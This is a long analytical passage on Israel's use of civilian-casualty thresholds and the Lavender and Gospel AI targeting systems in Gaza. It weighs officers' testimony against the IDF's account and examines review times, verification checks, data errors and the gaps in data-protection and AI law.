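The Malaka family's house, on the edge of Gaza City, had 16 residents before the war. By 16 November 2023 it held 52 people, according to two brothers who survived, and at least 42 of them died in a strike that Israel said was aimed at a tunnel. Kingsley calculates that the formula would have predicted only a handful of people in the house, because most of the neighbourhood had left. In an emptying neighbourhood, the formula could not have predicted more than the 16 prewar residents, so its estimate would have been below a limit of 20 however many relatives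 moved in.

American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check for civilians with drones. The Israeli military rarely counted the civilian dead after strikes, so officers had little way of learning how wrong the estimates were. Just Security considers relying on the model a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions, because Israel could observe almost any building in Gaza within minutes. It expects Israel to reply that nothing better was feasible early in the war and that a statistical estimate is better than none. That reply is more convincing for the first days than for the sixth week, when the Malaka house was hit. It also does not explain why reviews after the strikes rarely counted the dead.

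Israel acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods consistently complied with the law. It called the conflict unprecedented and cited the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians, all of which affected the precautions Israel could take. A senior officer said the leadership believed the country's existence was at stake. Israel also pointed to its evacuation orders, leaflets and online maps.

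Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. These figures suggest that the looser limits mattered in practice, though the campaign was also far larger than earlier ones. They can't show that a particular strike was unlawful, because the law applies the proportionality test to each attack separately, as the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains.

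### Does the number replace the judgement?

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees thresholds as part of a long trend towards turning legal judgements into numbers, which AI now reinforces. The argument starts from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who starts with an estimate of six deaths may stay close to six even when new information points to a different number. The threshold can also act as an anchor, making the same six deaths seem like many against a limit of zero but few against a limit of 20.

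On Dorsey's view, proportionality is a final safeguard, for cases where the attacker has taken every feasible precaution and still expects to harm civilians. When a force organises its approvals around a predicted death count, officers start with proportionality, which should come last, and they come to see those deaths as something to accept when they should be looking for ways to prevent them.

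AI speeds up both effects. Software can produce the casualty estimate automatically and make it look more exact than it is. It can also produce so many targets that officers skip the checks. Israeli officers used up much of their pre-war list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI tools, including Lavender, a database of suspected militants, to find more. Dorsey quotes a source who told *+972 Magazine* that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission even if the strike would kill 20 civilians, and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

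Anchoring is the weakest part of this argument. Dorsey offers no measurements of it among commanders. If anchoring is strong, a low threshold should protect civilians, which is roughly what Woods observed. The danger would then come more from high thresholds than from having thresholds at all. The phone model was simple arithmetic and did not need AI. In Gaza, AI mainly increased the number of targets to which officers applied the model.

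Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, defends thresholds. He and Wald, the general who had wanted to strike Mullah Omar, replied to the *New York Times* in The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*. They argue that a threshold only determines who may approve a strike, so that decisions pass to commanders with more experience and better information as the risk to civilians rises. In their view, the threshold does not settle whether a strike is proportionate or lawful, and the commander must take all feasible precautions on either side of it. They consider it normal to give junior commanders more authority in a ground campaign involving about 100,000 troops, and see Israel's decision to keep any limits as a sign of its commitment to precautions. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that such limits are not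 a war crime under the International Criminal Court's statute because the intent it requires is missing.

Corn and Dorsey agree on most of the law, and Corn and Wald even call precautions "far more operationally significant" than proportionality. Corn and Dorsey disagree about how officers behave once they have a casualty limit. Useful evidence would include how often officers refused strikes below the limit and whether approved estimates clustered just beneath it. Corn and Wald criticise the newspaper for leaving out the strikes that commanders called off, but they give no count themselves, and their favourable view of Israeli practice rests partly on briefings from the Israeli military. Their reply is also hard to reconcile with Gersten's account of why the limits began, because he remembers a limit that was meant to settle arguments about strikes as well as to decide who should have those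 arguments.

### A strike below the threshold

Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in two wars. In 2014 officers telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before bombing the house. Nobody died, but the warning also let al-Najjar escape. In October 2023, after the new order had made roof warnings optional, Israel bombed his siblings' home without warning and killed him and 20 members of his family. An attacker may weigh the risk of such an escape when deciding whether to warn, and Corn and Wald say that most law-abiding armies never give warnings like those used in 2014.

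Waiting can avoid that problem, because it doesn't alert the target. Suppose the man in the hypothetical case, at home with six other people, is a courier with no attack planned. It is nine in the evening, and a drone has watched the house for two days. Each morning, the other six left at eight and he stayed until nine. Under the October 2023 limit of 20, a mid-ranking officer could approve the strike at once, but under a limit of five, the same officer would have had to ask for higher approval.

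If a drone can keep watching and the man is unlikely to slip away overnight, waiting eleven hours is feasible and would probably save all six. Article 57 then requires the officer to wait, even if six deaths would have been proportionate. Corn and Dorsey would both say so. If the man is going to fire rockets at midnight, waiting is not feasible, and the officer must weigh the six deaths against stopping the rocket fire. The threshold gives the same result in both cases. The American estimation method would not necessarily prompt the officer to wait either. Its five standard techniques for reducing harm concern the fuse, the direction of attack, the aim point and any shielding around the target, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff separately advise analysts to study when civilians gather.

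The number of targets changes what is feasible. Waiting at one house takes eleven hours of drone time, so waiting at fifty takes 550. Striking all fifty that evening would kill about 300 relatives without any officer needing a superior's approval.

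## Lavender: short human checks on a long target list

According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), Israel's Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and officers spent about 20 seconds on each name they approved. If so, this is a clear case of nominal oversight. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reply that Lavender is a database and that an analyst must examine every target independently, which would mean that critics have mistaken one early step for the whole process.

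### What the officers described

Yuval Abraham wrote the article for the magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, after interviewing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine also shared their accounts with the *Guardian*, so the *Guardian*'s coverage is not independent confirmation.

The six sources were not all critics. Abraham says in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources in the security forces are whistleblowers, while others talk freely because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified. A senior officer he calls B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A grudge against the army therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole story, though candid sources can still misremember.

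The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of each man's rank, find out where he lived and establish when he was there, which was manageable for a few dozen names. The order of 7 October created a shortage of reviewers by adding the lowest-ranking fighters. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked them and had far too few people to investigate tens of thousands of them in the same way.

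The army's Lavender system used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People above a cut-off became potential targets. B. said that when officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores while their superiors shouted for more. At times the lower cut-off made police officers and civil defence workers potential targets too.

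The figure of 37,000 is therefore the length of the list at its peak, and it doesn't by itself show that the army listed too many people. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), Michael Schmitt, a scholar of targeting law at the US Military Academy, gives an estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 members for Hamas's armed wing when the war began. But a list of about that length could still include the wrong people.

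About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without reading the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

It is not clear what "correct" meant. +972 Magazine describes the test as affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they had trained it partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, some of the people they counted as correct were civilians. The result also applied only to the cut-off used at the time, and none of the officers mentions a second sample. A lower cut-off would include people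 who resembled known militants less closely, so the share of wrong targets would probably rise.

The reviewer still had to check that the target was male, often by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant the software had made a mistake. B. said the officers had checked more at first but stopped once Lavender proved right most of the time. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an estimate of civilian casualties. Another officer defended the practice because he thought investigating a junior militant in wartime was a waste of time. He accepted that the army would sometimes kill the wrong person.

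The officers disagree on how long this went on. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended because the army wanted to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved using Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, and another source said that everyone Lavender had marked was added to the tracking systems only some weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and without a reliable timeline nobody can say how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

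### From a name to a house

A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

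An alert can go out of date. One source described a case to +972 Magazine in which the target was at home at eight in the evening and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then he had left with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources knew of a strike on a private home that went ahead without another check, and the target turned out to be absent. The 90 per cent figure doesn't cover this kind of error, because the sample was used to check only who the men were. The army would rarely have discovered such errors afterwards, because for junior targets it had dropped its usual check on who had died.

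The choice of weapon added to the danger. Three of the officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save its more expensive bombs. One explained that the army would flatten a building of a few floors to kill a junior militant, but would leave him alone if he lived in a high-rise, because killing him there required a more expensive bomb.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF first used it in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, when it generated 200 target options, according to Mimran and Dahan (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*. In *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (2024), Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, and Jessica Dorsey contrast the 50 targets a year that the army once produced with the Gospel's reported 100 or more a day. Over a full year, that daily rate would be a more than 700-fold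 increase. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck over 22,000 targets in Gaza, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it was using AI to select many of them in real time. The 20-second reviews and the check that a target was male concern Lavender, and officers may not have treated the Gospel's buildings the same way.

### Israel's account

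The IDF rejects most of this. In its reply to the *Guardian* in April 2024, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of confirmed militants whom officers could attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said most of the munitions it used were precision-guided, and that onboard aircraft systems calculated where to release the rest.

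The IDF (2024) described the process in more detail that June and last updated its account on 19 October 2026. Under a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, only a trained and authorised analyst may identify a target. Lavender helps the analyst by compiling the information the army already holds on a person. The Gospel suggests objects that deserve a closer look, and the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate it is. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's conclusion.

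The file next goes to people from other professions, who add operational, legal and humanitarian advice. An operational commander, rather than the intelligence officers who identified the target, decides whether to strike. Every strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm, and the procedures forbid approving strikes by category.

The IDF also says it uses such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides them among civilians, so the relevant intelligence is vast and scattered. It argues that analysts are better informed and less likely to make a mistake when software finds the records they need. "If anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage", the IDF told the *Washington Post* in a statement that the NZ Herald republished.

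If officers followed these procedures, the charge of a 20-second review is wrong. But the account describes what the rules require, mostly in the present tense, while the officers were describing what people did in the autumn of 2023. The IDF has not said how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), Christopher Elliott compares the two sides and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

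The IDF's denial about prediction is the hardest part to accept. In 2023 "Colonel Yoav", head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides. He described software that learns from lists of known militants and finds people who resemble them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The army had used the software in May 2021 to identify Hamas missile commanders. The published quotations do not name Lavender, so the denial might be true of Lavender but not cover a different system that does what the officers described. In its longer account, the IDF does not repeat the denial but insists that its tools do not select targets autonomously.

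### What later reporting added

The *New York Times* investigation of December 2024 drew on more than 25 people who had helped to select and vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. It supports the background claim that the army turned to AI once its vetted targets ran out. The *Washington Post* also published an investigation that month. Renato Wolf, a legal scholar based in Australia, cites it alongside Abraham's article for both the scores and the check that a target was male, but his *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) still treats the facts as disputed. Both newspapers may have spoken to some of the same officers as Abraham.

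| Reported detail | Support for it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 100 | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine; the *Washington Post*; the 2023 lecture, on ranking and a threshold | Lavender is a database |
| 37,000 names | Four of the six officers | There is no such kill list |
| 90 per cent correct in a sample | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | No figure given |
| About 20 seconds a name | At least one officer, B. | No figure given; the rules require an independent examination |
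| Only check is that the target is male | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine; the *Washington Post* | An analyst verifies that each target is lawful |
| "Where's Daddy?" alerts | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | Not mentioned in either published account |

In *83% of those killed in Gaza are civilians per Israel's own data*, Abraham reported on a classified Israeli database of militants' deaths. Israel believed it had killed some 8,900 militants by May 2025, which would mean that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. That percentage covers all deaths in the war, so it doesn't directly measure Lavender's accuracy. But the database suggests that 37,000 is not the number of people killed because Lavender flagged them, since Israel had counted less than a quarter that many militants dead after 19 months.

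Noah Sylvia (2025) goes further, considering it clear that the IDF has used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, and cites the large number of targets struck in the first weeks. That number is good evidence of expansion but weaker evidence of careless checking, because a large enough staff could in principle have checked every target.

Israel may since have begun using the systems outside Gaza. Ynet's *The first AI war?*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, cites foreign reports that Israel was using both the Gospel and Lavender in that war. The IDF describes Lavender as a database about armed groups in Gaza, so if those reports are right, either the IDF has extended it or the name now refers to more than one thing.

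### The lawyers' disagreement

The lawyers object less to the software than to how people may have used it. Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in either system. He argues that both can help an attacker verify targets by surfacing intelligence an analyst would otherwise miss, and that in some circumstances failing to use them might breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, though highly critical, accepts that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass a weapons review, and faults how the IDF used them.

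Bo and Dorsey published their criticism the day after Abraham's article. They argue that speed, the number of targets and the complexity of the data together can make a reviewer's judgement "impossible or, de facto, meaningless", even though a person formally approves each target. They quote an Israeli official who said there was no time to "delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. They think an organisation that measures success this way has trouble showing constant care, because that duty requires it to plan around sparing civilians. They also cite action bias, the tendency to do something when waiting would be better. An officer told Abraham that the staff had "another 36,000 waiting", so they moved on when a strike fell through.

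Their argument depends on the press reports. They overstate those reports once, by applying the 90 per cent figure to the IDF's systems in general, when the officers gave it only for Lavender. The point about constant care doesn't depend on that figure.

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli legal researchers, answered them later that month. They call the reported 20-second check "alarming" if accurate, but say it comes at a very preliminary stage. They write that the intelligence officer's decision then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review the target and sometimes reject it. Schmitt similarly argues that the 20-second check is one step in a series and that critics have taken it out of context.

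This is the best answer to the critics, but two of Abraham's main witnesses weaken it. Both B. and another officer, A., served in what +972 Magazine calls a target operation room. If that is the room Mimran and Dahan have in mind, the officers were describing the later safeguard as well as the early step. A. said that the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice. Even a diligent target room might miss a case of mistaken identity. Its lawyers can judge whether a strike on a supposed militant would do excessive harm, but they won't learn that he isn't a militant unless someone shows them the evidence for listing him.

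Mimran and Dahan rely on the IDF's formal position, which cannot settle a dispute about practice. They concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting and urge the IDF to require, "without exceptions", a separate approval higher in the chain of command as well as the target-room review. Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems, and he finds reports that some analysts accept whatever the software produces "especially troubling". He adds that soldiers often distrust machines and prefer their own instincts, which can also endanger civilians.

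Schmitt and the officers describe different uses of Lavender. In Schmitt's example, an analyst already suspects a man because of an intercepted call about a rocket attack, and uses Lavender to find what else the army holds on him. In the officers' account, Lavender searches the population and flags suspects, so if a reviewer adds no evidence, the score is the only reason for suspicion. If that account is right, Schmitt's remarks on verification count against the IDF. He says that an officer can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a possible direct participant in hostilities who is not fighting at the time takes far more effort. A suspected junior militant asleep at home may be just as hard to verify, unless someone has already established that he belongs to the armed wing.

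### How long a proper check would take

At the reported 20 seconds each, the reported 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours to review, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, they would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts. A hundred reviewers would finish the list in about two hours at the faster pace and in 23 working days at the slower one.

This illustration combines the list's peak length with the time one officer says he spent on each name. Nobody has reported that officers reviewed all 37,000 names, and the half hour is an assumption for comparison. Still, a large army could plausibly assign a hundred people to this work for 23 days, and it could act on some names before finishing the list. But Israel had just suffered a devastating surprise attack and was preparing a ground invasion, so its analysts had other urgent work.

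B. said he approved dozens of names a day at 20 seconds each. At that rate, fifty names would have taken him about 17 minutes. At five minutes each, they would have taken just over four hours, leaving half a shift for everything else. He may have had many other duties, but on these numbers the length of the list does not explain why the check was so short. A better explanation is his own account of how the practice began, in which the officers stopped looking further because the software was usually right.

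### What checking for men could catch

Wolf treats checking that a target is male as a real type of precaution, in which a reviewer applies a test that the software has not. The benefit depends on how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer can catch this way. With this test, the reviewer could catch the mistake if Lavender had flagged a woman, perhaps because a militant had given her his phone.

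Checking for a male voice could not show whether a man was a civilian. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had passed his phone to his son, his older brother or a random man. Other sources mentioned men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and police and civil defence workers whose communications looked similar to a militant's. All of these men would pass the check, as would a teenage boy whose voice had broken. One source said that Lavender had marked some minors.

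Suppose ten of every hundred flagged people are civilians, and two of those ten are women. The check catches the two women, or 20 per cent of the civilians, and the reviewer approves the other eight, all men. If Lavender had already learned from mostly male examples to give women low scores, there would be even fewer women to catch.

If B. is right, officers knew what usually went wrong but used a check that did not look for it. Checking who had the phone now would have been more useful. That may have been difficult when the target was a man whom Israeli intelligence had never followed and whose voice it had perhaps never recorded. An analyst might still have noticed a sudden change in the phone's pattern of calls.

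Whether the 20-second check was part of a genuine precaution depends on facts the IDF could probably establish from its own records. If an analyst had already examined the evidence on each man, B. was taking a last look at a verified file, and Schmitt is right that the critics have isolated one step. Records of what the target room saw, and how often it rejected a name, would show whether anyone caught mistakes later. If a name instead went from Lavender to B. and then to the strike planners with only a casualty estimate in between, nobody had verified that this particular man was a lawful target.

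The IDF would then have to argue that checking the sample served as a single verification of everyone on the list. That check is the closest thing in the story to the testing Jensen demands of machines. The argument works only if "correct" meant a fighter rather than anyone on Hamas's payroll, and if the cut-off stayed where it was when staff took the sample, but B. says it moved whenever they ran short of targets.

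## Personal data behind the targets and the reach of data-protection law

A longer check on each name helps only if the reviewer can see the records behind the score and verify them. Software that scores people needs records on a whole, mostly civilian population: whom they call, who is in their contacts, where their phones go and what their faces look like. European law has detailed rules for civilian uses of such data, including a duty to keep it accurate and a right not to be judged by software alone. Most of these rules don't apply when an army uses the data.

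### How wrong records get into a score

The IDF has named only broad categories of data behind Lavender. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), by Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, lists them as geographic intelligence, intercepted signals, human sources and open sources. Andersin's shorter article for the Lieber Institute, *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, collects more specific inputs from press reports, such as patterns of communication, nicknames, and devices that militants had once used.

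Many of these records describe a person only indirectly, through a device or an image. A call record shows that a phone called a number, and a camera image shows a face at a checkpoint. Software has to infer that the phone and the face belong to the same man before it can infer anything about him.

The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side changes how it operates to surprise the other. Civilians change their habits too. A man who sleeps at a different address every few nights might stand out in peacetime, but not in a city whose residents have fled their homes. A model trained on peacetime records would keep classifying him as unusual until someone retrained it.

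Other records are mislabelled, such as those of the ministry employees whom Lavender's developers reportedly counted as militants. A scoring model also needs examples of people who are not targets. Andersin quotes a 2021 assessment by the Gaza Conflict Task Force, which found that the IDF lacked data to teach its algorithms what is not a target. Suppose that 60 of every 100 known militants regularly phone a certain government office, but so do 50 of every 100 ordinary residents, because it pays pensions. Phoning the office is then only weak evidence that someone is a militant, and the software can't learn that without reliable civilian examples. The assessment is five years old, and the IDF says it regularly updates its dataset and verifies the data.

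Errors can also spread from one program to the next, a risk the ICRC describes for any process in which several systems feed a single decision. If a voice-matching program attributes a man's call to his brother, a second program may add the caller's contacts to the brother's file, and the scoring model may then count both the call and the contacts against the brother. A reviewer reading the file would see what look like separate reasons for suspicion, though they all come from the same mistake.

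### What the reviewer can trace

Andersin separates several problems that "opacity" covers. Outsiders may not know how developers built and trained a system, and users may be unable to explain why it produces its results. Both users and developers may also be unable to work back from a particular recommendation to investigate it. Andersin calls this last problem a lack of traceability, and it matters most to an officer verifying a target.

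If a score is built from 300 inputs, checking them all at one minute each would take five hours. Even that might not explain the score, because many models weigh inputs in combination, and 300 inputs form 44,850 pairs, not counting larger groups. Removing one input may also barely change the result if others carry much the same information, so there may be no single reason why the man scored 80.

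Some software can list the inputs that most raised a person's score. If a man's list begins with 14 calls to someone recorded as a militant, the officer learns what most raised his score, but still has to find out whether he was the one using the phone, whether the other person was a militant, and what they talked about. That takes the recordings, their dates and someone who speaks the language.

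The list can also mislead an officer who treats the score and the 14 calls as two separate pieces of evidence. The software already counted the calls when it calculated the score, so seeing them on the screen adds no new evidence. To confirm the score independently, the officer needs something the software did not use, such as fresh surveillance or an informant who knows the man.

Two men can score 80 for different reasons. One discussed a rocket launch on a recorded line, while the other resembles known militants in 200 small ways. An officer might check the first claim in an hour but could not practically check the second. If the screen displays only the number, the officer can't tell which kind of evidence produced it or judge how much doubt remains.

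Few commanders could have retraced all the intelligence behind a paper file, but they could ask the analyst how he knew, and he could name a source. An analyst who has only a score from the software can't do that. But a tool that only gathers existing records, which is how the IDF describes Lavender, could show the source and date of each one and leave the officer better informed than a paper file would.

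### Andersin on facial recognition

A face match seems easier to check than a score, because the officer can look at both pictures. The software converts a face into numbers and compares them with stored ones, either to confirm one person's identity or to search a database for an unknown person. The result is always a probability, so someone must choose a cut-off, as with Lavender's scores. A stricter cut-off misses more of the people sought.

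Armed forces have used biometric data in this way for years. Andersin cites a US government audit which found that US forces had used it to capture or kill 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Israel's Unit 8200 used tools including Google Photos in Gaza to pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. An Israeli officer told the newspaper that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The reported consequences were wrongful arrests and interrogations, not strikes. It is not publicly known whether face matches are also used in Lavender, and Andersin treats this only as a possibility. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* reports little information so far about targeting with facial recognition, but predicts that it will happen soon because some states already have drones with the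 software.

Bad light, movement and awkward camera angles make mistakes more likely in a place like Gaza, and even a low error rate produces many mistakes across a large population. Andersin imagines a search of 200,000 people with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that the system wrongly flags one civilian in a thousand. That is about 200 people, not the 2,000 given in the article. The share of flagged people who are misidentified depends on how many real targets there are. If 500 of the 200,000 are real targets and the system finds 450 of them, about 200 of the 650 people flagged, or roughly three in ten, are not targets.

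Andersin also wants armed forces to train such systems on faces that represent the people they will scan. In support, Andersin cites a 2018 study in which commercial programs guessed the gender of dark-skinned women far less accurately than that of light-skinned men. Those programs are old and did a different task, so their error rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of face matching today, although representative training data still matters.

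The more basic limit in Andersin's analysis is that facial recognition can identify a person but can't determine their legal status. Even a perfect match can't confirm that the file correctly lists the person as a fighter, or that they haven't surrendered. Facial recognition is therefore more useful for finding a known individual than for telling fighters from civilians in a crowded district.

The law may even require facial recognition for the narrower question of identity. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, has argued that an attacker who has the technology may be obliged to use it, because Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Andersin takes the argument seriously. It implies that a rule against keeping faces in military databases could itself lead to strikes on the wrong people.

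### What data-protection law would demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would be a demanding standard for a target list. Its accuracy rule requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, in light of what the data are for, so a file that could lead to a man's death would need far more checking than a mailing list. Its purpose limitation rule forbids reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, so a record of a man's application to visit a hospital could not simply go into a system that scores suspected militants.

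The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them. European regulators do not accept token human involvement as enough to avoid this rule, and require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. European law therefore has a test for whether human oversight of a loan decision is nominal, but the test does not extend to an army's approval of strikes.

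| Law | Rules that would bear on a target list | Position of armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Accuracy; purpose limitation; limits on decisions by software alone | It does not cover activities outside EU law, such as member states' national security |
| Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data-protection treaty | Similar principles | It covers them, but states may legislate necessary and proportionate exceptions for defence and must keep independent review |
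| EU AI Act | Representative training data; human oversight of high-risk systems | It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes |

Convention 108+ has the broadest reach, because states must justify each exception. But they can make exceptions to its rules on accuracy, purpose limitation and automated decisions, and the treaty does not bind Israel or the United States because neither is a party.

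The most striking gap is in the AI Act. For many civilian systems that identify people remotely by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities have some leeway. The Act places no such duty on an army that uses the same software to choose whom to attack. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, points out that the Act also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and that war has no equivalent rule because the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions did not have data in mind.

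Two other bodies of law might fill part of the gap. Human rights law, including the right to privacy, continues to apply in war, as Viveros Álvarez argues. *What militaries need to know about data protection* warns that applying it alongside IHL is difficult in practice, may create conflicts between the two, and could lead human rights bodies to supervise wartime conduct. Andersin's Lieber Institute article points instead to the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in enemy hands. The Convention forbids coercing them to obtain information and requires respect for their persons and honour. Compulsory face scans at a checkpoint might breach the ban on coercion if a face counts as "information", but no court seems to have decided whether it does.

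### Lubin's argument from constant care

Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks the law of war already provides much of the protection that these exemptions remove. In the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care*, he bases this view on the duty of constant care. That duty covers military operations in general, so on his reading it applies to collecting and storing data meant to support combat. It also has no time limit, so it applies to files that an army compiles in peacetime.

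Armed forces cannot comply with Article 57 without such files. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Armed forces keep "target banks", with cards that record a site's coordinates, its military value and any sensitive places nearby. A weapons store on one of these cards may later become a kindergarten, so an army must keep the cards up to date to verify its targets, as the outdated record at Minab shows. Lubin regards this duty as an early form of the GDPR's accuracy rule.

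Lubin also suggests that constant care should bring in other data-protection principles, such as confidentiality and purpose limitation. In his view, the duty protects dignity and privacy as well as life, partly because a related article on defenders' duties refers to "dangers", a broader word than damage. An occupying army that gathered civilians' personal data and neglected basic cybersecurity might therefore violate the duty. He presents all this as a "temporary gap filler" until states agree on proper rules.

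Michael Schmitt, writing in the same book as Lubin, considers it an open question whether the opening paragraph of Article 57 restates customary law, and finds its meaning in concrete situations uncertain. Its customary status matters because Israel and the United States are not parties to the treaty, so the duty binds them only if it is also customary law. Lubin answers this doubt by citing a judgement of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which found that no state appeared to contest the duty, but he agrees that its meaning in practice is uncertain. He proposes considering how close a data operation is to combat, and concedes that this "proximity test" is subjective. It would be hard to apply to an archive used at once for policing, border permits and targeting.

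The step from accuracy to the other principles is the weakest part of the argument. Accurate files keep civilians from being bombed by mistake, which is the purpose of Article 57 on any reading. Confidentiality and purpose limitation protect other interests and can work against verification. Suppose an aid agency compiled a list of families sheltering in a school so that it could distribute food. Strict purpose limitation would keep the list from the officers choosing targets, even though the list would show them that the school was full of civilians. Lubin's version of the duty allows a commander to weigh these interests, but then it gives the commander little guidance.

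Whether or not constant care protects privacy, an army that must verify its targets must also take feasible steps to keep its target data accurate. Andersin similarly suggests that the duty may require accurate biometric data and target files throughout an operation, but accepts that its application to decision-support systems remains unsettled. Neither argument provides a regulator, and a person listed in a target file still can't ask to see or correct it.

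### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed that the Israeli military was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The newspaper later described this as part of a mass surveillance operation, a description reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* (2025). According to Truthdig's *Ireland Calls Out Microsoft’s Role in Gaza Genocide*, an opinionated account, insiders had told reporters that the military used the calls in lethal operations. Their testimony connects the archive to targeting, but it doesn't show that a scoring system used the calls.

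Nine days after the report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibited this type of use. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) said the company had found evidence supporting elements of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company completed its inquiry in June 2026 and promised tighter human rights controls on work with national security agencies.

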